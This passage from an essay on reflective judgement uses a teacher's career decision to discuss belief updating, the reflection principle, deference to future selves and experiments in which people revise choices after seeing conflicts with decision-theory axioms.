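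Augenblick and Rabin applied the measure to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved about 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and people whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess, because reports of a true belief of 50 per cent would have to be scattered over a range almost fifty points wide to produce it. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

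Beliefs can move too much when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little when they cling to a first impression. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If Ruth is like them, she will change her mind too much in response to one anecdote from a laboratory worker and too little in response to the contract.

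The measure misses some errors. At 50 per cent the factor (2p − 1) is zero, so someone who always jumped from 50 to 75 would pass every time. So would someone who ignored half the evidence. A single record also rarely proves much. For a person who starts at 50 per cent and eventually learns the truth, the best cutoff that Augenblick and Rabin prove is a total movement of about 2.07, roughly two full swings from near-certainty of one answer to near-certainty of the other. Ruth is unlikely to move that much in ten days.

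### Why free information should help

Ruth cares about the later figure because she will act on it. Suppose the options are worth this much to her:

| | Evenings free | Evenings not free |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | +10 | −20 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

At 60 per cent, taking the job is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so she stays. If the visit leaves her at 90 per cent, taking the job is worth 7 and she takes it. If it leaves her at 30 per cent, taking the job is worth −11 and she stays. Before the visit, she can expect 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.5, compared with 0 if she decides now.

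Savage and the statistician I. J. Good each proved that this holds generally. As Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, puts their result, free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates correctly on what she learns for certain. Whatever she learns, she can still choose the option she would have chosen without it, and sometimes she will see a better one. In symbols, where e is a possible result and a an option,

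Σ P(e) × max_a EU(a | e) ≥ max_a EU(a)

Graves extends the theorem to uncertain evidence, as when Ruth half-hears somebody in a corridor complaining about late nights.

The theorem doesn't cover the recruiter's talk because the talk changes her belief without informing her. With her belief at 80 per cent, the job would seem to be worth 4, so she would accept. Her present estimate, which is better founded, is that the job is worth −2, so by that estimate the talk would leave her worse off by 2.

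The proof also applies only when getting the information uses up nothing of value, and ten days of thought use up time. It also assumes the kind of decision theory that Allais rejected. Suppose someone prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and is offered a chance to learn, before he chooses, whether the ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, he must choose between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and if he is prudent in Allais's way he may take the certain sum. He would then end up following Gamble 3, which he now thinks is the worse gamble, so by his present preferences he should refuse the information.

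### When a later self deserves less trust

William Talbott described a diner who is eating spaghetti and knows that she will forget this meal. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten, so she will give a probability of 10 per cent to having eaten it tonight. The reflection principle implies that she should now be only 10 per cent sure that she is eating spaghetti. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not start believing that she can fly. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind.

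Van Fraassen originally defended the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose Ruth is 60 per cent confident that A is true, and she sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. She charges 60 cents, which she thinks is fair. After the recruiter's talk she will think 80 cents is fair, and she will buy the ticket back at that price. She loses 20 cents whether or not A is true. Van Fraassen argued that something must be wrong with beliefs that expose a person to a guaranteed loss.

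Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, replies that such bets can reveal two different faults, incoherence and self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its denial is incoherent. Ruth only doubts herself, because she expects to believe something later that her evidence won't support. Raising her confidence to 80 per cent today would protect her from the bookmaker, but her opinion about her evenings would then fit her evidence less well.

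Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. Few of us are, so Briggs adds a version with a discount:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D_r

Here D_r is the amount by which Ruth expects r to exceed what her evidence by then will justify. It is negative if she expects to be too cautious. Briggs uses Patrick Maher's example of Persi, an eloquent magician who will convince you of whatever he says about a coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, his guess has an even chance of being right. You will end up certain, but he has only a 95 per cent chance of being right, so D is 0.05. For the recruiter's talk, D is 0.20. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so Ruth can use it to see where the discount goes, but she has to work out the size of the discount some other way.

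She also can't discount the view she expects to reach just because she dislikes it. In a case Briggs adapts from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but she knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, provided she really expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, though many people feel she should wait until it arrives. That seems right to me, because if self-doubt were too easy to invoke, anyone could use it to ignore an unwelcome forecast.

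### Trusting a later self without matching it

Even a sensible later self can break the reflection principle. Suppose Ruth is 50 per cent confident of A, that her evenings would really be free. She knows that a month of thought would leave her at 90 per cent if A is true and at 20 per cent if it is false. Her expected later credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which doesn't match her present 0.5. And since she would reach 90 per cent only if A were true, supposing that she will reach it should make her certain of A today. The later Ruth stays at 90 per cent because she isn't sure how well she has reasoned. Yet she is closer to the truth than the present Ruth whether or not A is true, so it would be strange not to trust her.

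Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call advisers of this sort modest, because they are less than certain that their own opinions deserve deference. They propose a weaker condition. You defer to someone's opinions if, for any decision, you would rather let those opinions settle it than your own, as if you were giving that person power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates:

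E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

The condition applies to any uncertain quantity, such as the number of evenings Ruth would work each month. If she supposes that her later estimate will be at least t, her present estimate, given that supposition, should also be at least t. The month of thought meets this condition, but the recruiter's talk does not, because her present estimate stays at 60 per cent even when she supposes that her later one will be 80 per cent or more.

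Dorst and colleagues also describe an adviser who is reliably wrong. Suppose Ruth's credence in A is now 50 per cent, and a month of brooding would move it to 20 per cent if A is true and 80 per cent if A is false. Her expected later credence is still 50 per cent, so the brooding passes the predictability test, although she would lose every even-odds bet she made by following her later opinion. A foreseeable change is therefore a reason to look more closely at an influence, but deciding whether to trust it requires further evidence.

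People can also limit their deference to certain questions. As Dorst and colleagues point out, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Ruth might likewise trust her later self about the hours but not about how much they matter.

### From beliefs to values

When Ruth hands a decision to her later self, she assumes that her later self will use the same table of payoffs. If the month of thought also changes what she cares about, her later self may choose well by her new values but badly by her old ones. Neither Good's theorem nor the power-of-attorney condition covers that case.

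Briggs gives an example on the border between beliefs and values. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university where every professor thinks people may choose what to believe, and she is 90 per cent sure that studying there would make her a theist. She should take that forecast seriously if she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but ignore it if she thinks studying there would ruin her standards of evidence. A change in values raises the same question, but it is harder to answer when no independent fact, like the existence of God, could show which values were correct.

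L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by comparing outcomes in the usual way. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but you can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and the change would alter what you want. Paul thinks having a first child can be similar. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

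The vampires' approval is weak evidence that the change is good because the change itself would produce it, like the approval of Carlsmith's readers after the novel had made them egoists. Regret among the vampires would be much better evidence against the change. If they still wish they had refused, even though their new values favour the change, someone deciding whether to become a vampire has good reason to hesitate.

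Agnes Callard is more willing to give a future self authority. In *Aspiration* (2018) she considers a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music, though it still often bores her. The student can't yet fully see why the music is worth her time. She treats her present reasons as provisional and looks up to the listener she is trying to become. Her position lies between holding a judgement and deferring to it, since she already grasps some of the music's value and learns more as she works. Requiring this kind of work gives some protection against influences like LSQ, which need no effort or understanding from the person they change. But a recruit to a cult can also work hard to become a worthy member, so effort alone doesn't show that the new values are better.

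In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose, leaving out the past, that today's Ruth rates staying at 8 and leaving at 5, and that in ten years she would rate staying at 2 and leaving at 9. If today's self has a weight of 0.8, staying scores 6.8 and leaving 5.8. If the two selves count equally, staying scores 5 and leaving 7. The choice here depends on the weights, which the reflection principle can't supply. The calculation also assumes that both selves rate the options on the same scale, and that Ruth's later values will be the same whether she stays or leaves. If each choice produced a self who was glad of it, she would need to consider both selves.

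A similar problem of scale affects Augenblick and Rabin's measure. Their test works for probabilities because these lie between 0 and 1. When people report the expected value of some quantity, large swings can be rational if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. The researcher therefore needs to know how uncertain the person was or what limits the possible outcomes have. Ruth's rating of the job is more like an expected value than a probability, and no later event will reveal the correct rating the way her first month's timetable will reveal the hours.

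The analogy with belief holds best where a value depends on facts. If Ruth wants the job for its free evenings, better information about the hours should change how much she wants it, and she can defer to a later self who has that information. The same is true of tastes she can discover by trying things, as in Sobel's ice cream example. The analogy fails where reflection would change how much weight she gives her pupils' needs relative to her salary, with all the relevant facts unchanged. She may still welcome such a change if she can follow the reasons for it, but a forecast that it will happen gives her no reason to adopt it now. She should therefore keep her estimate of the hours separate from the importance she gives them in her ten-day record, so that on the tenth day she can see which has changed.

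## Finding out what people judge after reflection

On the tenth day Ruth will have an answer, but it will be her reflective judgement only if her thinking produced it. She may instead answer out of tiredness or to please the friend helping her, and she might answer differently a week later. Economists have met these problems in revision experiments, in which people make choices, see an argument or a conflict between two things they have said, and can then change their minds. Most of these experiments grew out of Savage's disagreement with Allais. They allow only an hour or two for reflection and usually involve small sums, so they only roughly approximate ten days of thought, but hundreds of people can go through the same steps.

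The idea behind them comes from the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote. He calls behaviour rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after someone shows her an analysis of it. By this test, Savage's lunchtime choices were irrational for Savage, though the same choices could be rational for Allais. Gilboa would have decision theorists argue for their axioms and see who accepts them.

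### An argument against each choice

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried something like this on 29 people, using choices similar to Allais's. Anyone who violated the sure-thing principle read an argument for obeying it, and anyone who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's side. Then they all chose again. Few of the people who had violated the principle switched to obeying it, and violating it was still the most common pattern.

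Many economists took this as support for Allais. But 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis, and the gambles were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by answering carelessly. There is somewhat less reason to worry about demand effects, where people change their answers just to please the experimenter, because most of the violators kept their choices right after an expert had explained why they were wrong.

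### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, worried that people might change a choice out of embarrassment after an authority explained the rule they had broken. They therefore asked people to pick their own rules first, so that any later conflict would be between two of the person's own decisions. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, earned about $14 each.

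In the first stage, each person considered eighteen rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles with prizes of up to $30. Six were axioms of standard decision theory. One of these, transitivity, says that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Another six reversed these axioms, so the same person would get C instead of A, and the last six were meaningless. For each rule, people said whether they wanted it to determine a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Their answer could affect what they were paid, because a random draw could select that decision for payment. About 85 per cent wanted the axioms to determine their choices, and only about 10 per cent wanted the reversed rules to. Someone who accepts whatever an experimenter offers, or who dislikes deciding, would have accepted both kinds of rule.

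In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck took the gambles from earlier studies because people tend to break the axioms when making these choices. People who had picked an axiom to follow were no more likely to follow it than people who had not. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

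In the third stage, people saw each of their conflicts on screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it and a neutral note that following the rule would have led to different choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table gives the results in per cent, including those from a later online study in which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested 500 people on the independence axiom alone.

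| Rule in conflict with the choices | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37 | 13 | 47 | 3 |
| Six reversed rules, laboratory | 124 | 33 | 35 | 20 | 11 |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47 | 16 | 34 | 3 |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40 | 24 | 31 | 5 |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41 | 22 | 31 | 6 |

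Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would not maintain once they understood what the axiom and their choices implied. They therefore count the 47 per cent in the first row as mistaken choices and the 13 per cent as mistaken rules. The second row suggests that people did not simply obey whatever rule they were shown. When they settled a conflict by changing only one side, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 218 of 277 cases, but to fit the reversed rule in only 25 of 69. Still, people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in more than a third of those 69 cases, and some of the changes in favour of the real axioms presumably came from the same habit.

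The conflicts that people left unresolved are hard to interpret. Some people may have been content with the conflict, for example because they liked a rule in general but wanted an exception in that case. Others may have stopped thinking about it, as fatigue also seems to play a part. People left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last. In another version, where people paid $1 to choose without a rule, which led to more conflicts, the figure rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

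The rows on independence matter most for Savage's case. This axiom says that if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Allais's gambles are the classic way to get people to break it. Online, 75 per cent of people wanted this axiom and 25 per cent wanted its reverse. But once their choices conflicted with the rule, people treated the two almost identically, and changes in favour of independence were no more common than changes in favour of its reverse. The revisions are therefore little evidence of whether people saw any merit in the principle. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier answers online.

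They also gave the online participants a test of cognitive reflection, in which the obvious answers are wrong. Of those who scored below average, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and 17 per cent dropped the axiom. Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to the axiom, we would expect the higher scorers to favour it more. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a more charitable explanation is possible, since people may fall back on a rule when they are torn. One participant wrote that the choices they switched back were the ones that had troubled them most.

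Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. The original analysis pooled the axioms, although the experiment tested some axioms with four choices and another with only one, and it treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. After correcting for this, they still found that people sided with the axioms more than with the reversed rules overall. But when they analysed each axiom separately, the difference was clear only for transitivity and for the axiom that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice among the rest. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second axiom, with smaller effects. There was no such difference for independence.

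Bayle and colleagues suspect that the other axioms are harder to understand because most involve mixtures of gambles. If so, some people kept their choices because they failed to see that they had broken an axiom, rather than because they rejected it. Such misunderstanding would also weaken Slovic and Tversky's result, since someone who stayed with Allais without understanding Savage's argument has hardly considered it.

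### Arguments that move people in opposite directions

In 2024 the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with 147 people and real money. Each person made thirty choices, two of which formed an Allais-type pair. The computer then showed them that pair again, with their answers and an argument against what they had done. They read how some economists would see their choices and that they were under no obligation to agree, and then they chose again.

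| First choices | Argument shown | People | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the sure-thing principle | Savage's | 60 | 32 (53 per cent) |
| Respected the principle | Allais's | 87 | 31 (36 per cent) |

Almost half the sample changed sides after the arguments, but the number of people who violated the principle only rose from 60 to 61, or about 41 per cent. It rose because two more people switched to a violation that neither argument recommended.

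Suppose an experimenter had shown Savage's argument only to the 60 people who violated the principle. More than half of them would have changed their choices, and she might well have reported that violating the principle is usually a mistake. If she had instead shown Allais's argument only to the other 87 people, she could have reported that over a third of those who obey the principle do so by mistake. Neither report would be justified. Arguments for opposite conclusions can each move people, so the fact that an argument moved someone does not show that it moved them toward their reflective judgement.

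The experiment does not show which side has the better argument either. Savage's argument had the higher success rate, but the two groups differed from the start because people had sorted themselves by their first choices. Each person also read only the case against their own first choice. Someone who switched to Savage's side had never read Allais's reply, and might have switched back after reading it. People therefore made their second choices after reading only one side, which is a weak way to reflect by any of the standards Ruth considered.

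Many people might also have switched without any argument. If a group learned nothing and each person had a 41 per cent chance of violating the principle each time they faced the pair, then on the second occasion 59 per cent of the earlier violators would obey it and 41 per cent of the others would violate it. The actual figures were 53 and 38 per cent, so chance alone could produce this much switching. But chance cannot easily explain which violations people ended up with. At first, the pattern that Allais defended was about as common as its reverse, for which nobody has offered an argument. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. People seem to have taken in what they read, at least enough to give up choices that nobody had defended.

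Humphrey and Kruse argue that demand effects cannot explain their results, since people who were just doing as they were told would have followed both arguments equally often. The unequal rates are good evidence against a pure demand effect, but a smaller one could still have made people more likely to follow each argument. In an earlier experiment, Kruse showed some people both arguments and others only the opposing one, and the two groups switched about equally often. This suggests that people in the second group did not switch simply because they saw only one argument.

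### How the design can change the verdict

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reworked Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with 237 students in Bonn and four axioms. They called a violation a mistake if the person finally endorsed the axiom and corrected the choices, and intentional if the person finally rejected the axiom and went on violating it. About a quarter of the cases fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70 per cent of those were intentional. Most of the remaining cases contained no violation, and about 15 per cent were too mixed to classify.

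This nearly reverses the earlier finding, and Herweg and colleagues made three changes to the design that could each have contributed. First, they left out the reversed and meaningless rules. A sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one, so the contrast may have raised support for the axioms in the original study. Without it, average support was 61 per cent. But the absurd rules also measured people's willingness to agree with anything, and the new experiment has no such measure. The consistency rule also differs between the two studies. The original rule was to make the same choice whenever the same two gambles came up, while the new one covered gambles that offer the same chances in a different arrangement, which is a less obvious demand.

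The second change was to display the gambles so that people could see what each would pay in the same event. One pair looked like this:

| Chance of the event | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble is better by the usual standard, because both give a 20 per cent chance of €30 but the first gives a 62 per cent chance of at least €9 and the second only 58 per cent. Yet someone who chooses the first may land in the last column and get nothing, knowing that the second would have paid €30. The display gives people who dread this regret a reason to break the axiom, so it could make violations look more deliberate.

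The third change was to the revision stage. People reviewed all their choices bearing on an axiom together, including those that already agreed with it, and the experimenters called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Someone who sees that she broke an axiom twice in the same way may realise that she meant to, or that she keeps making the same mistake, so it isn't obvious in advance how this change would affect the result.

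To test the effect of the display separately, Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the plain lists of prizes that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. They also checked whether it mattered that the original study had analysed only people who wanted to follow an axiom in the first place, whereas theirs included everyone. The table shows the percentage of clear violations they classed as intentional.

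| Axiom | Everyone | Only those who first wanted the axiom | Plain display, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance (take the gamble with better chances) | 45 | 13 | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73 | 43 | 83 |
| Consistency | 75 | 45 | 71 |
| Branch independence | 91 | 63 | 87 |

The plain display made dominance so easy to see that nobody violated it, but it hardly changed the results for the other axioms. Restricting the sample to people who first wanted the axiom matters much more. It lowers the share of violations that are intentional by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, and only dominance then shows clearly more mistakes than intentional violations. The two studies partly address different questions. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked how people who accept a rule treat their own breaches of it, whereas Herweg and colleagues asked how many breaches are mistakes among people in general,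 many of whom never accepted the rule. The second question is better for someone deciding whether to correct a stranger's choices.

The last row is the closest to Savage's disagreement with Allais. Under branch independence, if two gambles share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another shared one should not change your preference between them. Savage assumed this when he ignored tickets 12 to 100. Nine out of ten clear violations were intentional, although nobody had shown these students Savage's table or told them why he found it convincing.

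### Showing two framings at once

Savage changed his mind after seeing the same gambles in a second form. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, built an experiment around that kind of comparison. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same investments in several forms. One was a decision tree with one chance event after another, and another gave the final amounts with their overall probabilities. The two forms are equivalent, but 25 per cent of students chose a particular investment when they saw the first and 43 per cent chose it when they saw the second.

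When a student's choices differed between two forms, the computer showed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match then picked the one that better represented their preference. Students could also keep both choices or reverse both. Benjamin and colleagues relied on each comparison being simple enough for students to see for themselves whether the difference should matter, and never stated an axiom.

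The study also included placebo revisions, in which the computer asked the same question about choices that already agreed. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs were changed to be consistent, while only 1.9 per cent of the placebo pairs were altered. Being asked to reconsider was evidently not enough to make students change their choices. But the placebo screen told students that their choices agreed, while the screen for inconsistent pairs told them that their choices differed, which may itself sound like criticism. The placebo therefore controls better for a tendency to change answers when asked than for a wish to look consistent.

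The students became steadily more consistent. They contradicted themselves on 22.4 per cent of the comparisons at the start and 8.4 per cent by the end of the second session. But some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and the rate of this inconsistency was about 14 per cent at both the start and the end. Allais thought it reasonable to care about a guaranteed gain one could have had, and these students seem to have kept a similar concern through two sessions of questioning.

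A student can remove an inconsistency in either direction, so consistency alone does not show that she has come closer to a settled view. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared each student's choices across the two sessions. The first answers in each session agreed 68.1 per cent of the time, and the final answers agreed 72.2 per cent of the time. The increase is some evidence of movement towards settled views, because students who were only removing inconsistencies could have reached different answers each time. But the gain is only about four percentage points, and more than a quarter of the final choices still differed.

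Of the students who changed an answer, 46 per cent said they had made a mistake at first, but 38 per cent said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. For the second group, the experiment may have created the judgement it was supposed to uncover. Savage noticed something similar when he found that three of his own preferences ran in a circle. When he looked at them together, he found that one or more was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The phrase "not any more" leaves open whether he had discovered what he preferred or changed it.

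Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's revision of his choices between Allais's gambles shows that a person can reason their way into satisfying an axiom, and that a theorist might help others do the same. They deny that this lets an outsider identify and correct people's errors, because there may be no fault apart from the conflict itself, as with Savage. A preference reached by argument also isn't automatically sounder than the one it replaces, because it can be no more secure than the argument's premises. One of Savage's premises was his preference for keeping a gift of $500,000, which was as much a gut reaction as his original choice.

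A revision experiment can therefore record which judgement a person stands by after seeing the conflict, but it cannot show that the discarded judgement was a mistake in any deeper sense. The experimenters in Ohio, Bonn and Cornell were right to let people decide for themselves which side of the conflict to change. These decisions may be enough to estimate people's reflective judgements, provided that the judgements last.

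### Judgements that change by themselves

Some answers change even when nobody has argued with the person. In the Cornell experiment, some students happened to get the same sums of money in both sessions. Their first answers in the second session matched their first answers weeks earlier only 72.5 per cent of the time. This shows how unstable a first answer can be, although some of the changes may have come from the round of reconsideration the students went through in between.

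Moral judgements drift too. In 2024, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues reported asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They asked the same people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, people departed from their usual answer roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average, and more often when they found a case difficult or took longer over it. If an experimenter had given these people an argument between two sessions, some of the drift would have looked like persuasion. This problem is worst for hard cases, which are also the ones where people most want advice and a test would be most useful.

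Random drift averages out over many people or many repetitions, but the effect of order does not if everyone hears things in the same order. In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects against order effects by giving professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other, they can push a man into its path. People who consider the pushing case first are more likely to judge the two alike. The philosophers were as susceptible to such effects as everyone else. The order of the cases even influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reach reflective equilibrium by testing principles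 against cases.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects, or the effect of describing a public health programme by the lives it would save or by the deaths it would allow. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these questions, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. The pause was short, and days of thought with a good critic might have helped more. But the result counts against the common assumption that telling people to stop and think will remove an influence they would disown.

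In Ruth's record, a coin toss decides whether she first hears the case for leaving or the case for staying. If a hundred teachers each tossed a coin, the order effects would roughly cancel out across the group, but a single toss doesn't remove the effect on Ruth. To check for it, she would have to go through the arguments again later in the opposite order. If she then reached a different answer, that would be a reason to doubt that either was her reflective judgement.

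### A protocol

The experiments suggest a procedure that combines their better features. None of them used all of it.

1. Ask for the person's choice and, separately, for any principle they want such choices to follow. Do this before they hear an argument. A separate group can rate some reversed principles, which measures how readily people agree with anything without making the real principles look good by contrast.
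2. Show the choice and the principle together and say in neutral words how they differ. Let the person change the choice, the principle, both or neither, and ask why. Include people who rejected the principle from the start.
3. Mix in placebo revisions of choices that already fit the principle. Keep the number of revisions small, because tired people leave things as they are.
4. Give everyone the strongest argument on each side, with a reply to each. Half of them should start with one side and half with the other. Then let them revise again.
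5. Repeat the questions some weeks later, in the opposite order and without reminding people of what they said. Include a few questions on which they have heard no argument, to see how much their answers drift anyway.

In the second step, Ruth might compare her plan to start the new job in March, before the exams, with her principle that people who depend on her should have time to make other arrangements. She could then postpone the job, weaken the principle or decide that this is a fair exception. As a placebo, her friend could ask her to reconsider a judgement that already fits the principle, her verdict on the colleague who left after giving a term's notice. If she starts revising that verdict too, she is probably just responding to being questioned.

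The delayed repeat then shows how precise her answer is. Suppose she rates her inclination to leave at 40 out of 100 on the tenth day and at 52 three weeks later, when nothing relevant has happened. Her reflective judgement may be around 46, but she cannot determine it exactly from these ratings. If a former colleague's story moves her rating from 50 to 45, she cannot tell whether it brought her closer to that judgement. If the story moves her from 90 to 60, it probably did, because 60 is nearer than 90 to both of her considered answers.

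## Testing whether an influence helped or only persuaded

Ruth has already heard her former colleague's story about working evenings, so she can't find out what she would have concluded without it. A researcher could get closer to an answer by randomly choosing which of several hundred teachers in her position hear the story and which get ten days to reflect.

### Four groups

This produces four groups. Everyone rates their inclination to leave teaching from 0 to 100, and the letters stand for the average ratings.

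| | Answer at once | Answer after ten days of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| No story | D | C |
| Story | A | B |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, any large difference between the groups must come from the story or the reflection. A persuasion study usually has only the first column, so it measures how far the story moved people (A − D) but not whether they would endorse the change. The second column gives two estimates of the reflective judgement, B from people who heard the story and C from people who didn't.

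The numbers in the next table are made up. In every case, the story raises the average from 40 to 62, so a persuasion study would find the same 22-point effect. The movement columns use the same formula as before.

| D | A | C | B | Movement judged by C | Movement judged by B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62 | 58 | 60 | +14 | +18 | toward |
| 40 | 62 | 42 | 44 | −18 | −14 | away, and reflection undoes it |
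| 40 | 62 | 42 | 61 | −18 | +20 | none |

In the first row, teachers who reflect end up near 60 whether or not they heard the story, and the story alone brought teachers to almost the same place without ten days of reflection. In the second row, teachers who reflect end up in the low forties either way. The story moved people about 20 points too far and reflection brought them back, but too late for a teacher who resigned on the first day.

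In the third row, the story changes the judgement people reach after reflection. It may have told them something true that they could not have worked out by thinking, such as how often the company's staff work late, or it may have given them a false belief that nobody could check. To find out which, the researcher can give both reflecting groups the real working hours and the best reply to the story. If C then rises to 61, the story had supplied a relevant fact. If B falls to 42, it had worked by being one-sided. If the two averages stay apart, the story resembles Carlsmith's novel, and the verdict depends on whether reflection should include the story.

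B and C can also differ without changing the verdict. If D is 40, A is 50, C is 58 and B is 75, the movement is +10 whether it is measured against B or C.

The comparison needs many people. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 100 members, giving each average a standard error of 2.5. In the first row, C lies between D and A, so the movement judged by C equals 2C − D − A. Its standard error is 2.5 × √6, or about 6, so the estimate of +14 has a margin of about 12 points either way. Halving the margin takes 400 people per group. People may also drop out during the ten days, and if those who disliked the story leave first, B will be too high.

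Even with larger groups, comparing averages can miss that a story helps some people and misleads others. Suppose everyone in the first row starts at 40 and the story takes everyone to 62. On reflection half of them would reach 90 and the other half 26, which averages 58. The story moves the first half 22 points closer to their reflective judgement and the second half 22 points further away. The average gain is therefore zero, although the comparison of group averages gives +14. The researcher might notice that ratings in the reflecting groups cluster at two values, and could then compare teachers who differ in some way recorded beforehand, such as whether they have small children. But nobody can reflect both with and without having heard the story, so the researcher can only infer whether it helped any one person from the results for similar people.

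### Two minutes to think about an argument

*Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) reports an experiment with a similar design, except that everyone heard an argument, either a strong one or a weak one. If people use time to weigh reasons, more time should make a strong argument gain more persuasive force than a weak one.

Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair did nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent the birth of children with poor chances of survival, and since no child was possible here, disgust alone can't justify condemning the pair. The weak argument was that making love is the ultimate expression of love, so more siblings doing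 it would mean more love in the world. Some participants gave their verdict immediately and others after two minutes.

Among 142 people from a Harvard study pool, the strength of the argument affected only those who had the two minutes. In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 Czech and Slovak students. The students rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

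| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument did slightly better in both rows, but chance could easily produce differences that small, and the extra time made no difference to its advantage. A second replication had 717 participants. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which covers both replications, reports a very small effect of argument strength in the larger one, and the effect was again no greater for people who had time to think. It concludes that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the sample.

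The Czech students were much less accepting than the original participants. About 65 per cent of those in the first replication answered 1 or 2, so a weak argument had little room to do worse than a strong one. They also answered on their phones in lecture halls, where two minutes may not have encouraged much thought. Still, the replications were far larger than the original, and nobody should now rely on a short pause to separate good arguments from bad ones. (Another experiment in the 2012 paper has fared no better. It found that people made more utilitarian judgements after answering trick questions that reward reflection, and FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a later attempt that didn't reproduce this.)

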